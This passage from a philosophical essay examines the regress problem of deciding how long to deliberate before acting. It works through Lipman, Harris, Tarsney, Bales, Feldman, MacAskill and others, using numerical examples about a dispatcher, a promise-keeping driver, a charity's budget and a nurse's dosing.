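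Each set of options brings uncertainty, and each uncertainty brings options for resolving it. Lipman looks for a *fixed point*, which here is a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set. If A is the set of ordinary acts and F is the operation that produces the enlarged set, he constructs

A, F(A), F(F(A)), …

and asks whether the series arrives at a set X for which F(X) = X. Going through all the finite levels is not always enough. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond them, in what mathematicians call a *transfinite* sequence, and proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point.

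At the fixed point, the agent takes whichever option seems best to her. She doesn't first have to decide how to choose, because every way of thinking about the options is itself an option. The second premise of the regress is therefore false in this model. The economist who describes the agent carries out the infinite construction, and Lipman says explicitly that the agent doesn't have to think it through.

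A limited agent can do what the model requires because she only has to act on her impression of her options, but Lipman allows that impression to be "totally inaccurate". A program whose memory held the false estimate that checks never help would send the crew to the fire at once, and by Lipman's standard it would have chosen the best option it perceived. Lipman has shown that economists can describe a limited agent, without contradiction, as choosing the procedure that seems best to her. This doesn't establish that she has deliberated for a sensible length of time.

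### When further thought is not obviously better

Someone facing a decision can ask whether she has thought of enough alternatives and which decision rule to use, and then how to settle those questions. In daily life she soon stops asking. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin asks what would make it rational to stop. Lin's answer is, roughly, that stopping is rational when further deliberation about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts.

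Lin's condition reverses the burden of proof in the regress by requiring an obvious advantage for continuing to deliberate, instead of a justification for stopping. It assumes that the agent can recognise such an advantage, but she doesn't have to quantify it, which makes the condition easy for a limited agent to use. A dispatcher should think for two more seconds if she can see that this would settle the matter, but she may act if she has no idea whether a longer check would help.

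A drawback of Lin's condition is that deliberation can be valuable without being obviously so. In the original rescue example, the minute's calculation had a net value of 0.2 lives, but a program without those figures might have no obvious reason to start it. The program could then meet Lin's condition by acting at once and still save 0.2 fewer lives on average. People also differ in what they find obvious, so a careless agent may be able to stop deliberating sooner than a careful one because she notices less.

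### Uncertainty about which norm to follow

A similar regress affects people who are unsure which moral theory or decision rule is right. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, gives the example of Ada, who has to choose between two environmental policies and doesn't know how to weigh future people against present ones. On three possible weightings, policy A scores 30, 20 and 10, and policy B scores 100, 10 and 1. Suppose she gives the weightings probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Policy A scores higher, 20 to 10, if she uses only the most probable weighting, but policy B scores higher, 34.3 to 20, if she averages the scores by probability. She needs a rule for choosing between these two rules, and she may be unsure about that rule too.

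This regress can arise even when calculation takes no time or effort. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress* (2024), states it for "unbounded agents", who can do any reasoning instantly and effortlessly. Such an agent never has to decide how long to deliberate, but she may still be unsure at every level which norms are correct. Conversely, a rescue dispatcher may be certain that she ought to maximise the expected number of lives saved and have no idea whether another minute's calculation would help her do it.

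In 2021 Philip Trammell showed that the regress of norms can settle on a definite answer. Suppose Ada gives two moral theories a probability of one half each, and they score an option 0 and 12. She is unsure how to combine the scores. One rule takes the average, which is 6, while a more cautious rule gives the lower score twice as much weight, which yields 4. Applying the same rules to these results gives 5 and about 4.67, and another round gives about 4.83 and 4.78. The results approach 4.8, so Ada can give the option that value without deciding which rule is right.

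Trammell's result needs strong assumptions. As Tarsney summarises them, the person must take only finitely many norms seriously at each level, and every norm must score every option on a common numerical scale. Each norm's score for an option must also lie strictly between the lowest and highest scores from the level below, unless those are equal. Some well-known norms break these conditions. For example, a norm that adopts the verdict of the most probable theory doesn't compromise between the scores from the level below. If Ada took seriously one rule that always adopted the lowest score and another that always adopted the highest, her range would stay at 0 to 12 for ever.

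The result doesn't apply directly to the time and effort that calculation takes. Trammell's levels all score the same options, so their scores can converge on one number. In the rescue case, each level concerns a different step (the calculation, the check, the search), and the value of one step need not lie between the values of others. Finding the limit can also take a lot of work. Harris objects that a man who sees a child drowning should not stop to calculate where an infinite series of norms converges.

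Tarsney instead concludes from the regress that at least one norm must bind people whatever they believe about it. Suppose a norm applied to someone unsure of it only if a higher norm took account of her doubt. Nobody should be completely certain of such norms at any level, so even an unbounded agent could never rationally choose anything, which Tarsney regards as absurd. He adds that if people can be wrong about what is rational, any general theory of rationality will apply to people who reject it.

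He proposes giving this status to the *enkratic principle*, which requires people to act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. In the version he adopts for the sake of argument, an agent should choose an option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*, which is the strength of the reasons for it averaged over her uncertainty about what those reasons are. The principle applies to her even if she doubts it, so the regress stops there.

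Part of this carries over to the question of when to deliberate. If some norm about when to deliberate binds an agent whatever she believes about it, she doesn't have to justify that norm before she follows it. Tarsney interprets Lin's solution as an appeal to a norm of this kind. But an agent with limited time may need a long calculation to find out which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness, and the principle doesn't settle how much of that calculation to do. Tarsney notes that when deliberation uses up time or other resources, there may be grounds to reject one of the premises of his own regress argument.

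### Act now or keep thinking

Harris's own solution, "when forced, do your best", carries over more easily. Harris points out that an agent can always deliberate further, so at every moment she is forced to choose between acting and continuing to think. She should take whichever option looks best given what she has considered so far. Like Lipman's model, this solution treats deliberation as an option alongside the acts, and so rejects the regress's second premise, but unlike the model it is advice that the agent can follow.

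In one of Harris's examples, Baxter is hurrying to an important presentation and sees a five-cent coin in the street. It isn't clear whether he should pick it up, but he can gain at most five cents by thinking about it, and arriving late and flustered would be much worse. So he should stop thinking, even though he hasn't settled what to do about the coin. Harris contrasts this with the proposal that people should reason through the levels until they reach their cognitive limits, which might leave Baxter still thinking about the coin when the presentation starts. Ada's decision may affect millions of people, so she should think for much longer.

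Harris devised the principle for the regress of norms and uses "deliberate" to mean reasoning about norms, but the examples depend on how long thinking takes, so they apply well to whether a calculation is worth the time and effort. They don't help Tarsney's unbounded agents, for whom thinking takes no time or effort, and Harris sets such agents aside as physically impossible.

Harris suggests that deliberation will end because its value gradually declines. As an agent thinks, she either resolves her uncertainty or learns that thinking won't resolve it. This is often true, but Harris doesn't prove it. The earlier case, in which the rescue depended on both the coach's doors and a bridge, is a counterexample. Before the program checked anything, the best plan for further thought was worth 0.09 lives. If it found the doors clear, the value of checking the bridge rose to 0.35. An agent who expected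 the value of thinking only to fall might have stopped too soon.

The principle also relies on the agent's initial judgement of what looks best. Harris allows this judgement to be quick and intuitive, which prevents a new regress about whether to deliberate. In a 2014 article in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli gives a reason to worry about such judgements. He imagines a doctor who is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child. She might prescribe it despite her doubts, or she might take a large swig of coffee, lose her doubts and then prescribe it. The child is in just as much danger either way. The doctor's confidence in the second case explains why she stopped deliberating, but it doesn't show that she was right to stop.

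Sepielli thinks it is still better to act after considering more levels of rules than after considering fewer. His main reason is that moral reasoning resembles gathering evidence, which almost always has some value according to Good's theorem. But the theorem assumes that gathering evidence takes no time and has no other drawbacks. If the child needs the medicine urgently, another level of reflection may do her more harm than good, just as the rescue program's check did more harm than good if it took longer than 24 seconds.

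A quick judgement about whether to keep thinking needs some connection with how useful the thinking is likely to be. Experience can provide that connection, as can a policy worked out before the emergency, but the coffee does not. If a dispatcher's sense of when to pause has proved reliable over several hundred calls, she has a good reason to act on it, and she does not have to review those calls while the crew waits.

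## What makes an act right and how to choose it

Premise 1 of the original argument permits a burdensome moral computation only if its benefit outweighs the burden. Someone who never calculated would comply with it, so it leaves open whether morality ever requires agents to calculate. Act consequentialism seems to require constant calculation, because an agent who ought to do whatever has the best consequences apparently has to work out which act that is.

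Suppose Ruth has promised to drive her neighbour to a hospital scan. As she is about to leave, a food bank rings to say that its driver is ill and that a supermarket will throw away a van-load of food unless somebody collects it within the hour. She can't do both. The food would help sixty families, and the neighbour could perhaps get a taxi, but he might miss a scan he has waited four months for. Ruth has all the information she is going to get. Working out whether to break her promise would be a moral computation, and if it takes more than ten minutes, he will miss the scan even if she decides to drive him.

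### Bentham's sum and Mill's almanac

Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that judges consequences by the happiness they contain. Jeremy Bentham, who first stated the theory systematically in the 1780s, also described how to do the calculation. In *Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he starts with one person affected by the act and adds up the pleasures and pains it would cause them, giving more weight to those that are more intense, longer, more certain or nearer in time. He includes the further pleasures and pains that these would lead to, then subtracts the pains from the pleasures. He does the same for everyone else affected and adds the results together. Ruth would have to do this for her neighbour, herself and the members of sixty families, then repeat it for the other act.

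Bentham concedes that nobody should expect people to go through this before every moral judgement. He says they can still keep the full procedure in view, and that the more closely they follow it, the more exact they will be. Ruth may therefore take a short cut, but Bentham doesn't say here which one or how much exactness to give up for speed.

In *What Utilitarianism Is*, John Stuart Mill (1861) replies to critics who complained that there is no time before acting to calculate the effects on general happiness. By the same reasoning, he says, Christianity could not guide anyone's conduct, because nobody has time to read both Testaments before every act. He argues that people have had all of human history to learn what murder, theft and lying tend to do. Sailors rely on astronomy without stopping to work out the Nautical Almanack, a book of tables that predict the positions of the sun, moon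 and stars. They "go to sea with it ready calculated", and Mill thinks people likewise go through life with their minds made up on common moral questions.

The comparison makes moral rules look a little more reliable than they are. Astronomers could check the almanac against the sky, but nobody has checked the rule about promises in that way, and Mill believed that the received rules needed a good deal of improvement. A sailor also had to take his own measurements and do some arithmetic before he could use the tables to find his position. Ruth has a similar problem because her everyday principles conflict. One requires her to keep her promises and another requires her to help people in need. Mill holds that people need to appeal to the principle of utility itself only in such conflicts, so on his account Ruth should go back to first principles in the ten minutes she has.

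An older and stricter view would excuse Ruth from calculating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind determines the rules but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". If the rule is to keep promises, Ruth drives her neighbour to the hospital without weighing the food against the scan.

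### The criterion and the procedure

In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) argues that critics of act utilitarianism confused two things a moral theory might provide. A *criterion of rightness* states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone uses it to choose. A *decision procedure* is the method an agent actually uses to choose. Act utilitarians had often offered both, and Bales thinks they shared the confusion.

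A Polish version of the article, Bales (1973), *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, describes the criticisms in detail. Someone who takes time to weigh the benefits of keeping a promise may break it through the delay. Critics also raise a regress, since calculating is itself one of the options and the agent must decide how to decide. Bales rejects the assumption behind both criticisms, that anyone who accepts the utilitarian criterion must choose by estimating and comparing consequences. He argues that the criterion puts no logical restriction on how people look for the right act, so a utilitarian may follow rules, toss a coin or consult a horoscope if that works. He advises finding out which methods have worked in similar situations.

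Bales compares a moral theory with Newton's laws. If a man in a burning building stopped to calculate his mass to find out whether a jump from the first floor would kill him, he would die in the fire. Nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are false or useless for dealing with the physical world.

This answers much of the original argument. If Ruth drives her neighbour to the hospital without thinking about it, and nothing else she could have done would have had better consequences, she has acted rightly. She didn't need to calculate first, or to know whether calculating would have been worthwhile. The criterion also applies to calculating, which is right if no alternative has better consequences. Steps 1 to 4 show at most that Ruth can't be sure beforehand whether calculating is right, not that she has to settle this before she can do the right thing.

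A habit can have good grounds even if it sometimes leads to wrong acts. Suppose people had a thousand chances to break a promise to do something that looked better. Breaking it would have been better by 6 units of value on 100 of those occasions and worse by 4 on the other 900. If they always kept their promises, they would act wrongly 100 times by the act-utilitarian criterion. If they instead calculated every time and were right in 80 per cent of the cases of each kind, they would break 80 promises rightly, gaining 480 units, and 180 wrongly, losing 720. The result would be 240 units worse than the habit, even if calculating took no time. To do better than the habit, they would have to be right at least 86 per cent of the time.

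The claim that it is sometimes dangerous to consult the principle of utility is not contradictory if utility is the criterion and consulting it is the procedure. The people in the example consult utility a thousand times and produce less of it. When Bentham heard that someone had raised this objection, he mocked it in a footnote as the claim that "it is not consulting it, to consult it". In 1822, he added that the objection had been shrewd and true after all, though for a different reason. The objector was a government lawyer, and a principle that requires the greatest happiness of the greatest number is dangerous to rulers who care mainly about their own happiness.

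### The boundary between Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare distinguished habit from calculation in moral life, using two levels that Gesang (2020) summarises in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*. At the *intuitive level*, people follow simple principles based on everyday morality. At the *critical level*, they calculate utility, which they do when, for example, their intuitive principles contradict each other. Hare also uses critical thinking to select the intuitive principles, whereas Mill, on Gesang's reading, accepts the ones people already have. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views of this type *indirect utilitarianism*.

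Ruth still has to know when to move up. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian, thought that people should follow rules of thumb when they have no time to think, or when the likely benefit of thinking isn't worth the time it takes. This is almost the same condition as premise 1, so Ruth faces the original question again when she decides whether to move up. Bales reports that critics turned this into a dilemma. If Ruth considers whether to follow the rule in this case, she is calculating again and the regress may return. If she doesn't, it is hard to see what justifies following the rule *in this case*.

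The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a justified policy can cover this case along with the others and include a signal for when to calculate. Suppose that, on the same thousand occasions, people calculate only if somebody would otherwise come to serious harm. This happens on 200 occasions, including 80 of the 100 on which breaking the promise would be better. They are still right only 80 per cent of the time, so they break 64 promises rightly and 24 wrongly, which gains 384 − 96 = 288 units. If each calculation loses 0.2 units through delay, their net gain is 248. Had they calculated on all thousand occasions with the same accuracy, they would have lost 440, because breaking the promise would be better on a much smaller share of those occasions.

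A signal like this works only if people can recognise it quickly, and a conflict between principles is not a very good signal. Gesang points out that a sensible set of intuitive principles would include "act efficiently" and "try to make a difference", which would often conflict with the others. Keeping almost any promise prevents a person from helping someone else, so Ruth could find a conflict every time she agreed to give someone a lift. She is also judging her own case, so if she finds her neighbour tedious, she may think the food is more urgent than it is. Mill admits that utilitarians are tempted to treat their own case as an exception, but answers that people can find excuses in every moral doctrine.

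Hare did not think philosophers could say in general when to move to the critical level, because that depends on how far each person can trust her own thinking and character. He is probably right, but Ruth would then have to judge her own reliability, which is hard to do well in ten minutes. Gesang complains that Hare also doesn't explain how to calculate at the critical level, and proposes further rules of thumb for doing so, such as concentrating on acts with a comparatively large potential benefit.

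### Whether anyone can use the criterion

Frazier (1994) discusses the objection that act utilitarianism is worthless for making decisions. He also discusses the reply that we can assess the theory solely as an account of what makes acts right, so its failings as a decision procedure are irrelevant. He considers this reply effective, "even if somewhat unappealing".

Frazier's reply protects the truth of act utilitarianism, because a claim can be true without being any use to the person who has to choose. But it doesn't give Ruth all she needs, since a utilitarian who wants to recommend a habit also has to be able to use the theory. The thousand occasions provided grounds for a habit only because the example stipulated how good each outcome was. In a real record, somebody would have to judge which broken promises had turned out well, including their effects on trust among people who only heard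 about them. If nobody could apply the criterion even roughly after the fact, no record could show that one habit was better than another.

Many utilitarians have tried to make their theory usable by turning from actual to expected utility. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that this does not help. He borrows a case from Frank Jackson in which Dr Jill can give her patient one of three drugs. Drug B would certainly cure him, but with uncomfortable side effects, an outcome worth 75. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely, worth 100, and the other would kill him, worth −100, but she has no idea which is which. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, she ought to prescribe whichever of A and C is the cure, but she can't tell which one that is. If she goes by expected utility, she should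 prescribe B, because A and C each have an expected utility of 0.

Some utilitarians therefore make expected utility the criterion of rightness. Others keep actual utility as the criterion and use expected utility as the decision procedure. Feldman objects to both views because a real doctor could not carry out the steps needed to calculate expected utility.

1. She has to list her alternatives. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on sale in the United States, so with different doses and combinations she has well over a million.
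2. For each alternative, she has to list the possible outcomes. Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might turn out, which gives each alternative thousands of them and perhaps infinitely many.
3. She has to put a value on every outcome. She doesn't know these values, and her own opinions can't replace them because she has never thought about most of the outcomes.
4. She has to give every outcome a probability, which is difficult for the same reasons.
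5. She has to multiply, add up the results and repeat the process for every other alternative, by which time her patient would be dead.

To find the act with the best actual consequences, an agent must know what each alternative would lead to. Feldman concludes that expected utility is, if anything, harder to use, because the agent must know everything each alternative might lead to and how probable each possibility is.

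Smart conceded that people often lack precise methods and must manage with imprecise ones, or even toss a penny. Feldman answers that a utilitarian who cares about actual utility can say the same, so if guessing is acceptable, there was no reason to bring in expected utility.

However, the two kinds of guess lead to different choices. A doctor who guesses which drug has the best actual outcome will never prescribe B, because she knows that B is not the best. She will pick A or C and kill about half her patients. If she instead makes a rough guess at expected utility, she will prescribe B and cure them all. If p is the probability that A is the cure, A's expected utility is 200p − 100, which is greater than 75 only if p is above 0.875. Jill doesn't need an exact figure for p, since she only has to know that she isn't nearly certain that A is the cure. Similarly, if breaking the promise would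 be either 6 units better or 4 units worse, Ruth should break it only if she thinks the better result is at least 40 per cent likely.

This reply treats "the patient recovers" as a single outcome and ignores everything that might happen afterwards. Feldman could object that nobody has shown this to be safe. Smart himself found it plausible that the remote effects of an act become less important, but said he did not know how to prove it. The reply also drops the claim that people can follow the expected-utility formula step by step in most situations. They can instead roughly compare a few obvious options, and Feldman allows that calculating may make sense when the options are few, the success rates are easy to look up and there is no hurry.

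Jill's case is also a problem for Bales, who suggests that a rule is effective if accepting it increases the number of right acts. By the standard of actual utility, a rule that always prescribes B never yields the right act, while one that always prescribes A yields it about half the time. It would be better to judge a procedure by the total value it produces, as in the example of the thousand promises.

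Feldman also doubts that maximising expected utility is what makes a person blameless. A doctor who has been drinking, gives up on his calculations and hands over the first bottle in the drawer still deserves blame, even though that drug happens to have the highest expected utility. Another doctor who checks his figures twice doesn't deserve blame when he prescribes the wrong drug because a burst of solar radiation has upset his calculator. When people don't know what to do, Feldman thinks it may be sensible, depending on the circumstances, to ask an expert, follow conventional morality, consult their conscience or occasionally toss a coin. He doesn't claim that any of these always works, so Ruth would still have to choose among them.

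### Duties and virtues

Giving up utilitarianism may not save Ruth any time, because interpreting a promise can take as long as forecasting the effects of keeping it. On a duty-based theory, her promise can make it right to drive her neighbour without her having to predict anything, but she may still have to work out what she promised. If she promised to get him to the hospital, she could keep her word by paying for a taxi, and collect the food herself. If she promised to go with him because he is frightened of the scan, paying for a taxi would not be enough.

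Duties also conflict. W. D. Ross, a severe critic of utilitarianism, held that we have a duty to keep promises and a duty to do good, and that no general ranking settles which is stronger in a particular case. Mill claims that such conflicts arise in every moral system and that only utilitarians have a standard for resolving them. That standard offers little advantage if applying it takes longer than ten minutes. A strict ranking of duties would be quicker to apply, and it is an obvious choice for the designer of a rule-based machine. But if promises always came first, Ruth would have to drive to the hospital even if the caller were trapped in a fire.

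A duty-based theory does give Ruth a reason, unrelated to time, to stop deliberating. Part of the point of a promise is that the person who makes it treats the matter as settled. If she reconsidered every time she had a better offer, her neighbour could not fully rely on her, even if she always turned up. Some philosophers go further and hold that merely considering certain options is wrong. Her promise limits when she should deliberate, but she still has to notice when a call is serious enough to reopen the question.

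Virtue theories usually define the right act as what a person of good character would do in the circumstances. This too is a criterion, and Ruth can meet it without asking what such a person would do. A kind and reliable neighbour often picks up the keys without deliberating. Gesang places such automatic choices, which come from virtuous attitudes, on Hare's intuitive level. For harder cases, Aristotle and his followers rely on *practical wisdom*, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and to deliberate well about it, which includes knowing when to deliberate. Ruth needs this ability, but naming it doesn't give her a method, and she can't acquire it in the short time she has to decide.

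Aristotle thought that practical wisdom comes with experience, which is plausible as long as people find out how their choices turn out. Ruth will see her neighbour the next day and hear about the scan. She will probably never meet any of the sixty families, so her experience may teach her much more about the harm of breaking promises than about the harm of keeping them.

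## What changes when the calculation is moral

Suppose Ruth followed all sixty families for a year and learned exactly what the food had done for them. She would still have to judge how much their meals mattered compared with her neighbour's scan, and nothing that happened later would show whether she had judged correctly. The formula for the value of computation takes such judgements as given. It also subtracts a single amount for the burden of thinking, regardless of who bears it, and assumes that thinking about an option does no other harm. Each of these assumptions can fail when the question is moral.

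### What a moral study is worth

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) applies the standard theory of the value of information to moral questions. It defines *moral information* as anything that should change someone's degree of belief in a fundamental moral claim, whether an experience, an intuition or an argument. Working through an argument from premises one already accepts is a moral computation, and the book values it the same way as a weather forecast, by how much it is expected to improve the choice that follows.

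Suppose a charity can spend its budget on a hospital programme worth 10 units for certain, or on better conditions for farmed hens, which are worth 40 if a particular moral view about animals is true and nothing if it is false. The trustees give the view a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.2, so helping the hens is worth 8 on average and they would fund the hospital programme by default. If a study settled whether the view was true, they would help the hens if it was and fund the hospital programme if it wasn't, for an expected value of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16. A study that uses a share f of the budget reduces this to 16(1 − f), which is more than 10 as long as f is below 0.375. The trustees should therefore be willing to spend up to 37.5 per cent of their budget on the study.

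MacAskill and colleagues reach a similar result with more realistic figures. The leader of a foundation has $10 million, which could buy 100,000 years of healthy human life through malaria prevention or improve the lives of 380 million hens through campaigns against battery cages. She is 99 per cent sure that improving the hens' lives has no value, but gives 1 per cent credence to the view that each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns are then worth 38,000 years on average, so she would choose malaria prevention. But there is a 1 per cent chance she would learn that the campaigns do 3.7 million years' more good, so she should be willing to spend about 27 per cent of a fixed budget to find out for certain which view is right. MacAskill and colleagues remark that philanthropists and governments almost never spend anything on moral evidence.

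An agent can also work out how much time a moral question is worth. A student called Sophie is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as equal benefits to strangers, and 5 per cent confident that they matter equally. On the book's figures, she should be willing to spend up to sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics if that would tell her for certain which view was right. She might learn most of what she needs in a few years.

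### Comparing values across moral views

These sums assume that a unit of value is the same size on every moral view. In the charity's case, the hospital programme is worth 10 whether or not hens matter. MacAskill and colleagues make the same assumption about a year of healthy life, though they call such comparisons potentially controversial. They discuss someone who thinks killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting die, but gives some credence to the view that the two are equally bad. If that view is right, letting someone die might be as bad as she thought killing was, or killing might be only as bad as she thought letting die was. Both versions rank her options the same way, but far more is at stake on the first.

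The trustees face this problem too if the view about animals implies only that N is four times as good as H. They still have to decide how that view's scale compares with the scale of their ordinary view, on which H is worth 10 and N is worth nothing.

| Value of H if the animal view is true | Value of N if it is true | Best expected value without the study | Expected value with the study | Largest share of the budget worth spending |
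|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | 8.5 (H) | 10 | 15% |
| 10 | 40 | 10 (H) | 16 | 37.5% |
| 100 | 400 | 80 (N) | 88 | 9% |

The choice of row changes what the study is worth, and in the last row it also changes the default action. The trustees can't work out which row is right from facts about hens or from a calculation within either view. To estimate what the study is worth, they therefore need a moral judgement much like the ones they hoped to get from it. They could study that question first, but this would start a regress like the one about which norms to follow. If they stop and use their present credences, they can average the study's worth over several rows, but the estimate will depend heavily on credences they may have barely examined.

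Some moral views don't fit into the calculation at all. One trustee may think the charity owes its money to patients who are already ill. On her view, spending a third of it on philosophy wrongs those patients, even if the study would lead to much more good.

### Whether to trust the answer

The 37.5 per cent figure also assumes that the study is certainly right. Suppose instead that it gives the correct verdict with probability r, whichever view is true. N becomes the better choice only if a verdict for the animal view raises the trustees' credence in that view above 0.25. If r is 0.9, the study is worth up to about 32 per cent of the budget, and if r is 0.75, it is worth up to 20 per cent. Once r falls to about 0.57, the study is worth nothing, because the trustees would choose H whatever it concluded.

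In the foundation's case, the value falls faster because the leader starts with a credence of only 1 per cent. At 90 per cent reliability she should spend up to about 19 per cent of her budget (the book gives 18.5), but at 75 per cent reliability only 2.9 per cent. At 70 per cent, no verdict would change her decision.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate how useful further moral research would be by looking at how many months they have already spent on it, how often they changed their minds, and how much that affected the expected value of their decisions. But this record doesn't show how often the changes were improvements. Tarsney raised the related objection that the changes might be a sign of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people who study moral philosophy meet more arguments than they otherwise would, and that self-interest and conformity also make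 people too slow to change their moral views.

This is some reason to think that study helps, but it does not give a value for r. The trustees need to know whether r is above 0.57, and knowing that study does better than chance does not settle that. An ambulance service can check its predictions against what happened to its patients, but the trustees can check the study's conclusion only against other moral judgements, which may share its mistakes.

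### When stopping early is negligent

The study takes resources from the charity's patients, who will also suffer if the trustees skip it and choose badly. When a mistake would harm other people, an agent may have a duty to find out more before she acts. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who should make sure that nobody is behind her car before she reverses. On Pongiglione's account, such duties derive from other obligations, such as the obligation not to harm people.

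Some theories of duty have trouble with this derivation. People often lack the information they need to apply a standard moral theory, so many philosophers have turned to *subjective* theories, which make a person's duties depend on what she believes about her options. Holly Smith (2014) argues in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* that subjective theories based on duties cannot correctly determine whether someone ought to gather more information before acting.

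A nurse is about to give a child a drug that she believes is safe, but she hasn't read his notes, which record an allergy. On a theory that makes her duty depend on her beliefs, she breaks no duty if she gives him the drug without reading them. If she does read them, she acquires a duty to withhold the drug, and fulfils it. She does her duty either way, so the theory seems to give her no reason to read the notes. A consequentialist who goes by expected value doesn't have this problem, because reading the notes makes a good outcome more likely, given what the nurse already believes.

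The theory could include a separate duty to gather information, but it would then need a standard for how much is enough. In *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, Swenson (2016) defends subjective duty-based theories against Smith with principles for assigning "deontic weight" to acts, roughly how much each act counts for or against doing one's duty. In *The Problem of Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach (2020) argues that these theories can use decision theory to evaluate the moral importance of information. For example, seriously harming a patient might count 1,000 against the nurse, and making him wait a minute might count 1. If one unread set of notes in 200 contains a warning that would prevent such harm, reading a set avoids 5 units on average, which is more than the 1 unit for the wait, so she should spend the minute. This works only if the weights are finite. If harming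 a patient counted infinitely against her, the slightest chance of finding a warning would justify another check, so she would keep checking and never give the drug.

The same reasoning applies to calculation. Suppose the nurse has read the notes and knows that the child weighs 12 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of the drug per kilogram, but she guesses the dose instead of multiplying. This is as careless as not reading the notes, so a duty to inform oneself is incomplete without a duty to work out what the information implies.

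American courts have a rough test for carelessness that comes from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand about a runaway barge. On this test, a person is negligent if a precaution would have been less of a burden than the accident's probability multiplied by the loss. When the precaution is further thought, the agent should continue if

B < p × c × L,

where B is the burden of thinking, p the probability that her present choice is a harmful mistake, c the chance that further thought would correct it, and L the loss. Unlike premise 1, this test states when an agent *must* calculate. If one guessed dose in 200 would seriously harm a child, and multiplying would prevent nine in ten of these mistakes, then a thousand calculations would prevent four or five serious injuries. At half a minute each, they would take the nurse just over eight hours, so she is plainly negligent if she guesses.

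The test adds up burdens and losses without regard to who bears them, but who bears them can matter a great deal. If the child's heart has stopped, the half-minute delay harms him, and the nurse should give the standard dose without calculating. In the ambulance case, the man with chest pain bears the delay, while the cyclist may gain from it. A dispatcher could defend her policy to both men if, before anyone knew who would call, it gave each of them a better chance of survival. A policy that always made people with chest pain wait and never benefited them would be much harder to defend, even if it saved more lives overall.

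An agent may also misjudge consequences that fall on other people. A tired nurse who guesses a child's dose saves herself half a minute, and the child bears the risk. If her hospital punishes mistakes and ignores delays, she may instead check every dose five times while other patients wait.

A general duty to reflect is hard to state usefully. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), a duty to question all of one's beliefs is poor advice, while a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help. Philosophers also disagree about when to blame someone who should have informed herself better. *Volitionists* blame her only if she was aware that she had to inform herself, while *attributionists* blame her whenever her ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Suppose it never occurs to the nurse to calculate the dose. A volitionist will excuse her unless she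 knowingly neglected something earlier, such as her training. An attributionist will ask whether she would have been more careful if she had cared more about the child. The attributionist's question seems better here, because on the volitionist view the nurse could escape blame by never asking herself whether to think longer.

### Acts that are not open to question

So far, the only harm we have considered from thinking is the resources it uses. G. E. M. Anscombe is a well-known defender of the view that it is wrong even to consider certain acts. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she attacked English philosophers for leaving it open whether it might sometimes be right to have a court punish an innocent person. She wrote that someone who really thinks, in advance, that procuring the execution of an innocent person is open to question shows "a corrupt mind". *Two Cases of Moral Corruption*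 treats this as a reason for excluding such people from philosophical discussion. Anscombe did say that she did not want to argue with them, but her main demand was that people exclude the act itself from consideration.

Anscombe thought some normally unjust acts could be acceptable in particular circumstances, so people still have to think about the circumstances. Destroying a man's machine without his permission would usually be unjust, but not if the explosion diverted a flood. She also distinguished someone who thinks in advance that the judicial execution of an innocent person might be an option from someone who has that thought in an actual emergency. She considered the second person merely tempted, as people normally are.

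If Anscombe is right, premise 1 is incomplete, because a calculation could be wrong even if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Her rule also saves time, since an agent who excludes an option never has to evaluate it. But the agent must first recognise that the option is forbidden. This is usually quick when the act is hanging an innocent man, but can be slow when it is a bombing raid that will kill people who live near a factory.

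In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might defend his saving her by arguing that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replies that a man moved by this argument would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife. The objection applies even if the extra thought takes only an instant and doesn't delay the rescue.

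### Cooperating without looking

People may have a practical reason to dislike calculation in friends and spouses. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, observe that good friends do each other favours without asking questions, although theories of reciprocity predict that people will help only when they gain more than they lose. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a model they call the envelope game.

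In each round, the first player receives an envelope that shows how tempting it is to let the second player down. She chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. The second player sees whether she looked and what she did, and decides whether to continue the relationship.

Suppose Ruth gives her neighbour a lift every week. She gains 1 unit each time from his company and his help in return. Unless one of them ends the arrangement, it has an 80 per cent chance of continuing from one week to the next, so it is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units to her. Letting him down would gain her 2 units in an ordinary week and 10 in an exceptional one. Three weeks in ten are exceptional, so the average temptation is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 units.

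If Ruth looks and finds an exceptional temptation, she will take the 10 and lose the arrangement. If she doesn't look, she compares the average temptation, 4.4, with 5 and gives him the lift. Her neighbour gains 1 from every lift and loses 4 when she lets him down. If she drove him only in ordinary weeks, he would average 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so he would be better off without her. It therefore makes sense for him to end the arrangement if he sees her looking, and for her not to look. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

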